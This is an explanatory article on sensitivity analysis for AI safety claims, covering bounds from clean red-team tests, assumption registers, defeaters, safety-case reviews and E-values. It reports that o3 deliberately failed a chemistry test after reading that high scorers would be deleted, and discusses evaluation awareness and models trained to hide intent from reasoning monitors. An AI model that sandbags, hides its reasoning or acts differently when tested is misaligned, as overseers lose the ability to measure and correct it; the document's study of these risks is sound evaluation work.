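# Sensitivity analysis for the hidden assumptions behind AI safety conclusions

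## What sensitivity analysis is and why a safety result needs it

Sensitivity analysis means varying or dropping an assumption behind a conclusion to see how the conclusion changes. Medical statisticians, epidemiologists, economists and engineers all use it, because almost every calculation from data relies on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Claims about the safety of AI systems rely on such assumptions too. A developer tests a model before release, counts how often it does something harmful, and infers how often it will do so once people are using it. That inference relies on assumptions about the test, the scoring and the model, as well as on the count.

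Suppose a developer gives a model 520 test prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. A judge, meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as harmful, flags none of the answers. The developer concludes that the harm rate in use, meaning the share of answers to real users that are harmful, is below 1%. The test size is realistic, since AdvBench, a widely cited public set of adversarial prompts, also has 520. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a clean result on a test of that size can show.

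### From zero harms to an upper bound

A test with no flagged answers doesn't show that the harm rate is zero. Kaur calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer once in every thousand prompts would still have a 59% chance of giving none in 520 prompts. A test with no flagged answers can, however, rule out higher rates.

Suppose that each prompt has the same probability p of drawing a flagged answer, and that the prompts are independent, so that the result on one carries no information about the result on another. The chance of one clean answer is 1 − p, and the chance of 520 in a row is (1 − p)^520. This chance shrinks as p grows. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean sheet would turn up only 5% of the time, and treat anything higher as ruled out:

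(1 − p)^520 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) = 0.00574, or 0.574%

The result is a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound, about one in 174. A shortcut gives nearly the same number. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the equation becomes 520p ≈ 2.996. Rounding 2.996 up to 3 gives the "rule of three", which says that after n clean trials the upper bound is about 3/n. Here that is 3/520 = 0.577%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for samples larger than 30, to surgeons who claimed zero deaths or complications in their own operations.

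The claim passes because the estimated upper bound, 0.577%, is below the claimed limit of 1%. Dividing the limit by the bound gives a safety margin of 1.73. Equivalently, the rule of three requires 300 answers with no flags to support a 1% limit, and the developer has 1.73 times as many. If only chance is considered, this is respectable evidence. A model whose answers were flagged 1% of the time would get no flags in only about one such test in 200. Kaur uses figures like this against critics who dismiss safety benchmarks as close to worthless.

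### The assumptions between the test and the claim

Developers would normally put a number like this into a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from older safety-critical industries and are still immature in AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described them as a goal the company was building towards, and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power.

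The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, lists what such a case needs: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. In the example the claim is "below 1% in use" and the evidence is 520 unflagged answers. The linking argument consists almost entirely of assumptions:

1. The test items are independent. Test writers often generate prompts from templates and paraphrases, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse its siblings. As an extreme illustration, if the 520 prompts fall into 52 families of ten and every family stands or falls together, the developer has 52 observations, and the rule of three gives a bound of 5.8%.
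2. The test resembles real use. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of requests puts no limit at all on the harm rate for a different set, unless something links the two. The harm could sit entirely in a kind of request that the test almost never includes and that users make all the time.
3. The judge catches harm. The calculation bounds the rate of *flagged* answers. Its relevance to harmful answers depends on the detection rate, the share of truly harmful outputs that the judge flags.
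4. The model behaves on the test as it would in use.

The assumption about the model's behaviour differs between capability tests and behaviour tests. A capability test measures what a model can do, for instance whether it can find and exploit a security flaw. The 520 prompts are a behaviour test, which many researchers call a propensity test. It measures what the model tends to do when it has the choice.

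Capability tests depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out what a model can do. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that these tests can establish a lower limit on a model's ability but not an upper limit. Their best example is the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common class of memory bug. When another team gave the same model better surrounding software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Treating the original 5% as an upper limit would therefore have understated the model's ability on this test by a factor of twenty.

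A model can score below its ability because evaluators elicited it poorly, or because it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, in which OpenAI's model o3 took a chemistry test containing a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a failing result.

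Behaviour tests face a related difficulty, evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models a mix of transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best. Models can therefore tell the difference when asked, but Li and colleagues did not measure whether they raise the question unprompted and act on the answer. They note that evaluation awareness could distort results in either direction, since a model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it infers that nothing in a simulation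 has consequences.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside organisation declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it was being tested.

### Why more prompts do not repair a false assumption

Running a bigger test reduces sampling error, which comes from which prompts happened to be in the test and how the model happened to answer them. A test can also have systematic error, or bias. *Principles and framework for assessing the risk of bias*, written for reviewers of environmental research, defines bias as a consistent deviation from the true value that arises from flaws in a study's design or conduct. According to *Can Systematic Reviews Inform GMO Risk Assessment and Risk Management?*, neither a larger sample nor pooling several studies can reduce bias.

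In an example with invented numbers, 2% of the model's answers are harmful, both on the test and in use, so the developer's claim is false. The judge catches only one in ten harmful answers, so it flags 0.2% of all answers, and a test of 520 prompts has a 35% chance of producing no flags. The table shows the result for three test sizes when the number of flags is close to the expected number.

| Test prompts | Answers flagged | 95% upper bound | True harm rate |
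|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 1 | 0.91% | 2% |
| 5,200 | 10 | 0.33% | 2% |
| 52,000 | 104 | 0.24% | 2% |

The claim "below 1%" passes every time, and by a wider margin as the test grows. The bound approaches 0.2%, which is the correct value for what the test measures, but the claim is about a different quantity. A reader who sees only the narrow interval from the largest test has more reason to be confident than a reader who sees only the smallest test, but is just as badly misled.

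Epidemiologists have long faced this problem. *Bias analysis applied to Agricultural Health Study publications*, a paper about herbicide research, argues that quantifying bias is most valuable when conventional confidence intervals are narrow, because those studies look ready to act on even though only their random error has been quantified. The usual alternative, a paragraph on the study's limitations, doesn't show how much the limitations matter. Safety evaluations with thousands of automated test items also tend to have narrow confidence intervals that account only for random error.

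### Sensitivity parameters and tipping points

Researchers need a number for how badly an assumption fails before they can say how much that limitation matters. This number is called a sensitivity parameter, and one of its values means that the assumption holds exactly. Epidemiologists often call these numbers "bias parameters". *Multiple-bias analysis as a technique to address systematic error* describes researchers setting them from expert knowledge and, when available, from studies that checked the measurements.

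*Choosing sensitivity analyses for randomised trials* (Morris, Kahan and White, 2014) gives a simple example. In a trial of an exercise programme, some participants don't turn up to have their muscle strength measured. The analysts fill in the missing values by assuming that these participants resemble comparable ones who did turn up. The trial data cannot test this assumption, and perhaps weaker people stay away. So the analysts subtract one unit from every filled-in value and run the analysis again. They can also subtract more, or add instead. The amount subtracted is the sensitivity parameter, and zero corresponds to the original assumption.

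For the 520 prompts, a convenient parameter for how closely the test resembles real use is the harm rate in use divided by the harm rate on the test. At a ratio of 1, the bound on harm in use stays at 0.577%. At 1.5 it rises to 0.87%, and the claim still holds. At 1.73 it reaches 1%, and the claim no longer holds. This ratio is the tipping point, the smallest value of a sensitivity parameter at which the conclusion fails. In its guidance on clinical trials, the US drug regulator, the FDA, names tipping point analysis as one way to characterise robustness, by finding how far the assumptions must be off before the interpretation of the result changes.

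The detection rate works the same way, except that it varies downwards from its ideal value of 1. If the judge catches a share d of harmful answers, the bound on harmful answers is 0.577% divided by d. A judge that catches 90% gives 0.64%, and one that catches half gives 1.15%. The claim holds as long as d stays above 0.577, so the judge can miss up to about 42% of harmful answers. This threshold is more useful than a caveat that "the judge may be imperfect", because someone can check a sample of harmful outputs by hand and see whether the judge catches more than 58% of them.

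A larger sample helps a little. A clean test of 5,200 prompts would have a bound of 0.058%, and the ratio of the rate in use to the rate on the test could then rise to 17.3 before the claim failed. With a larger clean test, the claim can therefore hold despite a larger error that multiplies the measured rate, but the test doesn't show how large that error is. If the model recognises every test and behaves perfectly on all of them, the measured rate is zero whatever the rate in use, and no number of prompts would be enough to support the claim.

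### Three questions under one name

"Sensitivity analysis" can mean at least three different exercises, so a report described as including one may contain any of them.

The most common sensitivity analysis in medical research checks whether the result changes with the analyst's choices. *A tutorial on sensitivity analyses in clinical trials* (Thabane, Mbuagbaw and colleagues, 2013) lists many such choices, including where to put the cut-off for an outcome, what to do with outliers, and which statistical method to use. Its survey of 135 articles in medical and health economics journals from January 2012 found that only about 27% reported any sensitivity analysis. Seventeen articles varied the method of analysis, and six varied what the survey classed as key assumptions. The same kind of check on the 520 prompts would mean rescoring the answers with a different judge or a stricter definition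 of harm.

Such checks are useful, but Morris and colleagues set three conditions on them. The new analysis must address the same question as the original, it must be able to give a different answer, and there must be real doubt about which answer to believe. Running the same deterministic judge over the same 520 answers again fails the second condition because the result can't change, so agreement between the two runs isn't reassuring. Using ten different judges could be a subtler version of the same mistake. Even if they all agreed that the answers were harmless, their agreement would have no bearing on whether the model had recognised the test, since all ten would be reading the same answers.

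A different kind of sensitivity analysis measures how wrong an assumption must be before the conclusion changes. It produces tipping points and related measures such as the E-value, which is how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away a difference between groups. This kind suits a safety claim best because it can deal with assumptions that no reanalysis of the data can test.

Modellers in engineering and environmental science usually use "sensitivity analysis" differently, to mean finding which uncertain input contributes most to the uncertainty in a model's output. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, reserve the term for this question, and give as a typical finding that one factor accounts for 70% of the variation in the output. They complain that economists use the term for robustness checks, and trace this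 usage to an influential paper by the econometrician Edward Leamer.

The modellers' question helps the developer decide what to investigate next. Suppose the developer can place the detection rate only somewhere between 0.5 and 0.95, and the ratio of harm in use to harm on the test between 0.9 and 1.2. Lowering the detection rate from 0.95 to 0.5, with the ratio held at 1, raises the upper bound from 0.61% to 1.15%. Raising the ratio from 0.9 to 1.2, with a perfect judge, raises the bound only from 0.52% to 0.69%. Saltelli and colleagues would vary both inputs together, but even this rough version gives the developer good reason to spend the next week checking the judge before writing any more prompts.

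## List the assumptions and find the load-bearing ones

The developer in the example could vary the detection rate because someone had already named it. An assumption that nobody has written down won't be varied or checked, so a sensitivity analysis starts with a list of assumptions. Few developers publish one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria. One criterion asked whether a company sets out the assumptions behind its measures against losing control of an AI system. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, because it acknowledged that such measures need assumptions, but it didn't state them for any particular measure.

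A developer can build the list in five steps:

1. Write the conclusion as a precise claim.
2. Walk back from the claim to the test results, one inference at a time.
3. At each inference, ask what must be true for it to hold.
4. Suppose that each answer is false, and ask whether the claim survives. If it doesn't, the assumption is load-bearing.
5. Record who could check the assumption, and how.

### Make the claim precise

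"The harm rate in use is below 1%" is more specific than "the model is safe", but it doesn't specify the system, the users, the period or what counts as harmful. Gaps like these can stall a review. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

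A rate also needs a stated denominator. If one request in 500 seeks help with something dangerous and the model helps every time, only 0.2% of all its answers are harmful. The claim "below 1% of answers are harmful" is then true of a model that never refuses a dangerous request. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, similarly warns that rates computed only over successful runs leave out important failures.

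Measuring harmful answers is also different from measuring harm. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that whether an output causes harm depends on how the system interacts with its surroundings. The 520 prompts test only the system's answers, so the developer should make claims only about answers.

Claims should also expire. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a draft safety case for RobotCorp, an invented robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. The main claim covers three months, and if the company moves to a newer model, the agent may not add code until someone validates the new version.

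With these points settled, the example's claim might read: "For three months after release, fewer than 1% of all answers this version gives on the public chat service, with its current instructions and filters, will be harmful under our written definition."

### Walk back from the claim to the count

The last step in the argument infers the harm rate in use from the harm rate on the test. This assumes that the test prompts are realistic and that the model behaves the same when unobserved. It also assumes that the developer released the same system it tested, with the same instructions, filters and tools, and that nobody trained the model on the test prompts. The first list of assumptions omitted these last two.

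The developer infers from "no answers flagged" that few answers were harmful. This assumes that the judge catches harm and that the definition of harm covers the harms people care about. Inferring the bound from 520 clean answers assumes that the prompts are independent.

A thought experiment can help find more assumptions. Imagine two models that give identical answers to all 520 prompts. One refuses dangerous requests wherever they appear. The other has a component that recognises these particular prompts and refuses them, while the rest of the model helps with anything. The 520 answers can't distinguish the two, so if the developer is confident of having the first model, that confidence rests on an assumption from outside the test. The same method works for a test of ability, since a look-up table of the right answers would pass it and could do nothing else. The second model and the look-up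 table don't have to be realistic, because the point is to make the developer say what rules them out.

Some false assumptions are harmless. The bound was calculated on the assumption that every prompt is equally likely to draw a flagged answer, which is surely wrong, since some prompts are harder to resist than others. Suppose that half of the 520 prompts draw a flagged answer 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average is 1%, and the chance of a clean test is 0.98^260, or 0.523%. If every prompt had a probability of 1%, the chance would be 0.99^520, or 0.537%. For a given average, unequal probabilities always make a clean test less likely, because the product of the terms (1 − p) is largest when all the p are equal. The bound is therefore conservative, and the assumption is not load-bearing.

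An assumption that looks like a formality can matter more. Suppose the developer ran the test on k candidate versions, all with the same flagged rate p, and released one that came through clean. If the versions' results are independent of one another, the chance that at least one comes through clean is

1 − (1 − (1 − p)^520)^k

Setting this to 0.05, as before, gives an upper bound of 0.57% for one version, 0.99% for nine and 1.01% for ten, so the claim holds if the developer tried nine versions but not if it tried ten. The bound rises less if the versions tend to fail on the same prompts, but the developer still has to say how many it tried.

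### A register for the 520 prompts

The table below is an assumption register for the example. The statuses are invented.

| Assumption | When the claim fails | Who could check it, and how | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge catches harmful answers | Detection rate below 58% | Outside reviewers collect harmful answers by hand and count how many the judge flags | Open |
| The definition covers the harms that matter | Harms outside it exceed 0.42% of answers | Specialists in each kind of harm read the definition and a sample of answers | Open |
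| The prompts are independent | They carry less information than 300 independent prompts | A statistician groups them by template and topic | Open |
| The prompts resemble real use | Harm rate in use above 1.73 times the rate on the test | Staff with access to usage records compare the requests | Open |
| The model behaves the same when nobody is testing it | The test sets no limit | Researchers with access to the model's reasoning and internals, in part | Open |
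| Nobody trained the model on the prompts | The test sets no limit | The data team searches the training data for copies and paraphrases | Open |
| The released system is the tested one | Depends on the change | A release engineer compares versions, instructions, filters and tools | Confirmed |
| The developer tried only one version | Ten versions or more | An auditor reads the log of test runs | Confirmed |
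| Every prompt has the same probability of drawing a flagged answer | Never | Nobody needs to | Closed |

Each limit is valid only if every other assumption holds. The 0.42% is the 1% minus the bound of 0.577%. It is found by subtraction because harms outside the definition add to the rate, whereas a weak judge multiplies it.

The register separates assumptions that are quick to check from those that are hard to check. A release engineer could compare the two systems in an afternoon, but running more test prompts would not settle how the model behaves when nobody is testing it.

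*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller record for challenges to a safety case, based on a survey of 46 papers. Two fields from that record would improve this register: the event that should reopen an entry, and the risk that remains after a fix. For example, an edit to the model's instructions should reopen the entry on the released system.

### Barnett and Thiergart's ten assumptions

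Developers who rely on capability tests can start from an existing list. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe the usual reasoning. Evaluators list the ways a system could cause harm, design simpler proxy tasks to stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do them. If it can't, they infer that it is probably safe to deploy. Barnett and Thiergart find three assumptions in this reasoning about existing models:

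- The evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm.
- A model that fails the proxy task could not succeed at the dangerous task by some other path.
- The evaluators' elicitation brought out what the model can do.

Barnett and Thiergart think all three assumptions could be justified when the worry is misuse by people. Evaluators then need only match what malicious people could think of and achieve, and the developer can give them advantages the public lacks, such as permission to retrain the model or a version without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart are much more doubtful about a system that causes harm on its own initiative. It might notice routes no human would, or succeed without the skill the proxy task measures. Because there is no human attacker to match, evaluators would have to get close to the limit of what the model can do, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current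 way to justify a claim that they had.

Claims about future models need more. Developers watch for precursor capabilities, weaker skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop when they see them. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions here. Three carry over: evaluators have covered the routes to harm, the proxy tasks measure the precursors, and elicitation is adequate. The other four are new:

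- The dangerous capabilities cannot appear without the precursors.
- The gap between the two, measured in computing power, is wide enough for evaluators to catch the precursors in time.
- Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, including data and algorithms.
- Their forecasts are accurate.

They think only the tracking is feasible in general, and that coverage of future routes to harm might become justifiable for misuse but was not yet. They say nobody could rigorously justify the assumptions about precursors and the gap, and that forecasters had no track record. Their division between misuse and autonomous systems therefore fits existing models best. For future models, some of the assumptions fail in both cases.

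Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. Regulators could then halt development if tests reveal unacceptable danger, if the list is missing, or if the justifications are inadequate. For high-risk systems, they want the assumptions to hold with very high probability. Given their own verdicts, this rule would stop work on any high-risk autonomous system whose safety case relied on capability tests alone. Whether an unjustified assumption should always stop work is a question about decision rules, separate from finding the assumption. The register also allows a middle course for some assumptions. If a judge misses 30% of harmful answers, the assumption "the judge catches harm" is false, but the claim can still hold. It's harder to see what the corresponding number would be for "we have considered every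 route to harm".

### METR's assurance checklist

An outside reviewer can't see most of what these assumptions concern and has to ask the company. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the argument and asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that METR expected to be load-bearing. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) reproduces the checklist.

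Several items concerned the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, which monitors read for signs of bad intent. METR asked Anthropic to confirm that training had not directly penalised the model for writing about scheming or deception, that the model did not do large amounts of computation between one visible piece of text and the next, and that METR could read the raw reasoning and not just a summary. On capabilities, METR asked whether Anthropic had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability, and whether the model had tools or features that METR didn't know about.

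Many of the items cover only *known* problems, so a developer that had never looked for any could honestly confirm them. The sandbagging item is stricter because Anthropic has to confirm both that nobody had observed the behaviour at any point in training and that the company had run monitoring that should have detected it. A register should likewise list, next to every "we have seen no sign of it", the check that would have shown a sign.

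Anthropic first answered that training had put only negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction mattered because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out and still act on them. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could hardly hide a deceptive motive without planning to do so in writing. METR thought training might teach a model to keep quiet about its motives without any such plan.

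METR still agreed that the risk was very low, citing experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities. Its disagreement over hidden reasoning only slightly reduced its confidence. But because the conclusion depends partly on the model's limited capabilities, the case for it becomes weaker as models improve.

METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic asked for volunteers with relevant knowledge and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one employee and noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is weak evidence. Interviews are also better at exposing false statements than honest mistakes shared by the whole company, and the answer about training pressure was corrected because of the request for details, not an interview. Anthropic has not published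 its answers, so outsiders can't see which assumptions it confirmed.

One of METR's criticisms was that Anthropic should make clear which evidence its conclusion depends on, so that readers know which results would overturn it. METR classed this as a minor issue, but it amounts to asking Anthropic to publish the second column of a register. In the running example, the developer would commit in advance to withdrawing the claim if a hand check showed that the judge catches less than 58% of harmful answers.

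### Use defeaters to find what nobody wrote down

In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason that a step in an argument might fail. Looking for defeaters uncovers hidden assumptions, because each defeater contradicts something the argument took for granted. In the example, "The judge has only ever seen English" is a defeater that exposes the assumption that the judge works in every language the users write in.

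The people who build a safety case are badly placed to find its load-bearing assumptions, since they want it to succeed. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare them to defence lawyers, who need a prosecutor. They suggest that the team attack its own case first, followed by colleagues from outside the team and then third parties. The team could, for example, run a pre-mortem, imagining that the case has failed and asking for the most likely reason. Checklists help at every stage, and *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) offers one drawn from published cases in safety-critical fields.

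The external review of DeepMind's case shows that outsiders can find weak assumptions. Six people spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model would need both awareness of its situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. This assumed that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for counter-examples and found two accidents, neither of which involved stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so the objection rests mainly on CrowdStrike, but one good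 counter-example is enough to refute the premise.

The list of assumptions can be long. The register in RobotCorp's draft safety case lists 18 defeaters, 17 of which are still open or unresolved. One is that a model might recognise a test and adjust its behaviour. The register rates this as highly severe for the argument that the model lacks the ability to scheme, but irrelevant to the argument that RobotCorp's controls would contain a scheming model. The same assumption can therefore be load-bearing for one argument and not for another.

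Barrett, Fox and colleagues count a claim as unsupported if it has an open defeater, meaning one that nobody has refuted, and they count every claim above it as unsupported too. By that standard, the 1% claim has no support until someone resolves the open rows of its register. Finding the tipping point can sometimes resolve a row by showing that the defeater, even if true, is too small to change the conclusion.

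Defeaters can also be useless or misleading. Gohar and colleagues complain that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work". They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team fills its register with minor problems and leaves out the serious ones.

### Why no list is complete

RobotCorp's main claim depends on the claim that the team has identified all the residual risks. The team recorded a defeater against this second claim: working with the agent may change employees' behaviour in ways that nobody can foresee. In a note on the defeater's severity, the team added that more evidence or better arguments cannot solve the problem. Every register has this difficulty, because "nothing else matters" is itself an assumption that nobody can confirm by inspecting the existing entries. Barnett and Thiergart call their own list non-exhaustive.

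A team can roughly estimate how many load-bearing assumptions it has missed with a method ecologists use to count animals. For example, one reviewer might list 12 such assumptions and a second, working separately, might list 10, with 6 appearing on both lists. The first reviewer then found 6 of the second's 10, or 60%. If that reviewer found 60% of all the load-bearing assumptions, there are about 12 / 0.6 = 20. Together the two found 16, so about 4 remain.

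The estimate itself relies on the assumptions that the reviewers work independently and that all assumptions are equally easy to find. Reviewers with similar training tend to overlook the same things, which makes their lists overlap more and the estimate too low. If the two lists were identical, the estimate would be that nothing was missing, even if both reviewers had overlooked the same assumptions.

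## Choose a method: tipping points, bounds and bias models

Several of the limits in the register come from dividing the claimed 1% by the estimated upper bound. This works when the sensitivity parameter multiplies the measured rate. It doesn't work for a hidden difference between two groups, and it is clumsy when some answers are unscored or the developer knows the detection rate only roughly. Statisticians have methods for all these situations, and the oldest comes from the argument over whether smoking causes lung cancer.

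### Cornfield's argument about smoking

By the late 1950s several studies had found that smokers developed lung cancer far more often than non-smokers. Nobody had assigned people to smoke at random, so some other difference between the groups could have caused the extra cancers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that certain genes dispose people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Schield (1999), in *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions*, describes Fisher's supporting data on twins, in which smoking habits differed in 51% of fraternal pairs but only 24% of identical pairs.

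A factor like Fisher's gene, which affects both who is exposed and who gets the disease, is a confounder. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues worked out how strong such a confounder would have to be to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. If smoking were harmless and the gene explained the whole difference, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. The ratio would be nine if only carriers got lung cancer, and higher if non-carriers sometimes got it too. At most one non-smoker in nine could then carry the gene, even if every smoker did.

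*Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) reports that heavy smokers had about 60 times the risk of non-smokers, so the gene would have to be at least 60 times as common among heavy smokers. Cornfield and his colleagues pointed out that nobody had found or suggested such a factor. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum, whom Schield quotes, called their argument an important conceptual advance. After Cornfield, critics who objected to an observational study because association doesn't imply causation could also be expected to say how large the hidden bias in that study would have to be.

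The argument doesn't prove that smoking causes cancer. In a commentary that Schield reproduces on a web page about Cornfield, the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke notes that a large relative risk only makes plausible confounders hard to find. He adds that a small relative risk allows more possible confounders, but doesn't show that any of them affected the result.

The twin data did not refute Fisher either. Schield compares Fisher's ratio of about two to one with the nine to one that Cornfield required, but concedes in a bracketed note that these are different ratios. Fisher's ratio measures how much genes affect smoking, while Cornfield's measures how much more common the gene is among smokers. Leppälä (2023) points out in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* that a ratio like Fisher's can be arbitrarily close to 1 however large the observed association. Fisher's difficulty was that he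 had no candidate gene that was as much more common among smokers as Cornfield required.

### From Cornfield's inequality to the E-value

Cornfield's condition covers only the link between the hidden factor and smoking. Leppälä credits James Schlesselman with adding a second condition in 1978, that the factor must also multiply the risk of cancer by at least nine. A short derivation shows that a factor that only just meets both conditions falls well short of explaining a ninefold risk.

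Let *a* be how many times more common the factor is in the exposed group than in the unexposed group, and let *b* be how many times it multiplies the risk of the outcome. If a share p of the exposed group has the factor, then a share p/a of the unexposed group has it. Give people without the factor a risk of 1 unit, so that people with it have a risk of b. The average risk is then 1 + (b − 1)p in the exposed group and 1 + (b − 1)p/a in the unexposed group. If the exposure itself does nothing, the observed risk ratio (RR), meaning the risk in the exposed group divided by the risk in the unexposed group, is

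RR = [1 + (b − 1)p] / [1 + (b − 1)p/a]

This ratio grows with p, so it is largest when p = 1 and everyone in the exposed group has the factor:

largest RR = b / [1 + (b − 1)/a] = ab / (a + b − 1)

With a and b both equal to 9, the largest possible risk ratio is 81/17, or about 4.8, roughly half of what Fisher needed. The formula approaches a as b grows without limit, which gives Cornfield's condition, and approaches b as a grows without limit, which gives Schlesselman's.

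Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, proved that the same limit holds for a factor with many levels, for several hidden factors together, and for factors whose effect differs between the two groups. In these cases a and b are the largest ratios between any levels or combinations of levels. They qualify the title by noting that the inequality needs no assumption about the confounder, but that a claim such as "a and b are at most 2" is itself an assumption.

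VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, reduced the formula to a single number, the E-value. Setting a and b to the same value E, and asking when the factor could produce the whole observed ratio, gives

E² / (2E − 1) = RR

E² − 2·RR·E + RR = 0

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The other root of the equation is below 1, so it has no meaning here.

Their main example is a study of infant deaths from respiratory infection. Infants who had only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die as infants who had only breast milk, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 8.7. The researchers had adjusted for age, birth weight, social status, the mother's education and family income, but not for whether the mother smoked. The E-value is

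3.9 + √(3.9 × 2.9) = 7.26

So a hidden factor could explain the whole association if it were linked to both formula feeding and infant death by a risk ratio of 7.26 each. If one link is weaker than that, the other must be stronger. Applying the same formula to the lower confidence limit, 1.8, gives 3.0, so both links would need a risk ratio of 3.0 for the interval to include no effect.

An analyst who can name the confounder can do better than the E-value. Suppose, as VanderWeele and Ding do, that 40% of the mothers who didn't breastfeed smoked, compared with 20% of those who did, so a = 2. Smoking could then produce only a risk ratio below 2, however much it raised the risk of death, so it can't explain a ratio of 3.9. To bring the lower limit of 1.8 down to 1, smoking would have to multiply the risk of death by nine.

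E-values and p-values can rank the same evidence differently. VanderWeele and Ding compare two more studies of breastfeeding. In one, breastfed children had 0.80 times the risk of leukaemia, with a p-value below 0.001. In the other, women who had breastfed for 6 to 12 months had half the odds of ovarian cancer, with a p-value of 0.006. The E-values are 1.8 for leukaemia and 3.4 for ovarian cancer, calculated from the inverse of each ratio because both are below 1. The evidence that an association exists is stronger for leukaemia, but a weaker confounder could explain that association.

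The 520 prompts have no E-value because they involve no comparison. E-values suit claims such as "the new version gives fewer harmful answers than the old one", when the evidence comes from users who chose their own version. They could also help assess evidence on whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Developers often claim that a safety difference is small. The usual E-value can't establish this, but an analyst can calculate how much confounding would be needed to hide a difference that matters. Linden, Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Conducting sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding in observational studies using E-values*, explain that the formula works for any target ratio if the analyst divides the observed ratio by the target and inverts the result when it is below 1. Suppose that users of a new version get 1.1 times as many flagged answers as users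 of the old one, and that the developer would withdraw the new version at 1.5 times. Dividing 1.1 by 1.5 and inverting the result gives 1.36, which has an E-value of 2.07. If cautious users moved to the new version early, their caution could hide an unacceptable increase if it was associated with both using the new version and getting fewer flagged answers, each by a risk ratio of about 2. The developer should also report the E-value calculated from the upper confidence limit, which would be lower.

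### The dispute over the E-value

Researchers took up the E-value quickly. In *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) found 87 papers published by the end of 2018 that presented 516 E-values. Critics soon objected. John Ioannidis and colleagues warned that a high E-value can be falsely reassuring, because dozens of weak hidden factors may add up to a strong one. Sander Greenland was concerned that a low E-value can cause needless alarm, because adjusting for known variables such as age and sex often removes much of the bias from hidden ones.

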